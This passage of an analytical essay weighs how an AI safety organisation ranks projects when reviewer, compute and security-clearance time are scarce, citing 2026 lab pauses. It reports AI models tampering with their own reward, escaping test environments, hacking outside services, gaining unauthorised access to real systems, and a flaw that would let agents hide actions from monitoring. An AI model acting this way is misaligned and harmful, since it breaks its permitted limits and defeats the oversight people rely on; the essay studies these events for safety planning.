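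Scores for easily checked work can also be too high, because the scoring program may reward the wrong thing. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards without doing the task as intended. In simulations, the model tampered with its own reward and broke out of its test environment to attack other systems. The experiment used training tasks, not research benchmarks, so it doesn't show how often a benchmark misleads researchers. But somebody has to check the scoring program, and if that took 20 hours for the automated sweep, D's ratio score would fall from 10.4 to about 2.1.

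Another response is to reserve some reviewer time for questions that are hard to judge. Reserving 40 hours for B would leave 25, exactly enough for A and D. The total would be 182 units, 8% less than the best set, which is a modest loss to accept in case the scores are biased. Reserving 60 hours for C would leave room only for D and reduce the total to 82. If the organisation has 18 hours left over each quarter, it could instead give those to C and finish it in the fourth quarter without displacing anything. B could finish in the third quarter on the same hours, though, so the organisation would still have to choose between B and C.

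Reserved time can't help if nobody knows how to judge the result. A reviewer who cannot tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one may spend sixty hours and only become confident in a wrong answer. In that case, the organisation should first fund work on how to check such arguments, and score that work by the later projects it would make possible. This may be slow, but it addresses the critics' concern more directly than a quota does.

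### When permission to run work is scarce

The limit can also be something that isn't listed in any budget. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Both companies stopped some of their work and allowed it to restart only under new conditions.

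| Company | Work that stopped | For how long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Less than five weeks | New safety practices for testers |
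| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, and longer for some | Automatic detection of escape attempts, and manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after a separate incident in September | 11 days | Attempts by its own agents to break out, followed by repairs |

Neither company describes its pauses as a change of binding constraint, so that reading is an interpretation. The best support for it is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra, its most advanced model at the time,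 were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so it was running a queue for clearance in order of priority.

Permission was scarce only for certain work, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after the largest run had restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. That order would make sense if OpenAI was approving the most valuable work first, but the report does not explain it.

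A simpler reading is that the companies thought some runs would do more harm than good without better safeguards. Such a run has a negative value score, so it isn't worth doing even when there is spare capacity. The two readings overlap, because an engineer who builds the missing safeguard both clears the run and raises its value. But they lead to different decisions when engineers are short of time. If the only problem is that shortage, the organisation might accept a quicker check for a valuable run. If the run's value is negative until the full check is complete, a quicker check isn't enough.

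This invented example shows how a shortage of security engineers' time can change a ranking. Suppose the six-project organisation still has 130 thousand GPU-hours and 65 reviewer hours, but its security engineers have only 25 hours to clear projects. D needs 40 of their hours because its agents write and run their own code. A needs 30, E and F need 10 each, B needs 5, and C needs none. The best set is now B, E and F, worth 96 units. The automated sweep, previously ranked first, can't run, and the interpretability study, previously left out, is now included. Ten more hours from security engineers would make room for A and B together, worth 130 units. Each extra hour would therefore add an average of 3.4 units, more than three times what an extra reviewer hour would have added before the shortage.

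Gains like that are a reason to move staff. Starting in April, before the July incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining (the first stage of training a model) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria protect well against inertia because they define in advance what will end the emergency.

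In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. More than 100 others were to follow, including senior technical leaders. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's measures as voluntary steps towards rules he wants governments to adopt. Anthropic therefore chose this limit on pretraining, but its staff still had to work within it.

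Less is known about OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety, but OpenAI's August post gives no staff numbers. Outsiders may also learn about a pause late. On 19 August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause in higher-risk training.

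Clearance uses other scarce resources too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models being monitored. If monitored models used all of D's 40 thousand GPU-hours, monitoring would need another 8 thousand, which is all the invented organisation has left after funding D, F, A and E. Any monitoring of the other three projects would then make GPU-hours scarce again.

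Clearing work quickly does not show that it is safe. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during OpenAI's September pause, its agents found ways to escape their test environments and reach the internet. The company says it fixed these problems before training resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

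An 11-day pause is too short to justify re-ranking a quarter's work, and it could begin and end between monthly price checks. The organisation should still keep a list of useful tasks that people can do without clearance during a pause, such as reading finished results, working on theory or repairing test environments. But OpenAI stopped frontier training twice between July and September. If pauses keep recurring, the organisation should ask for clearance hours on its proposal form and set a separate limit on them when it chooses projects, even in a quarter when all its work is running.
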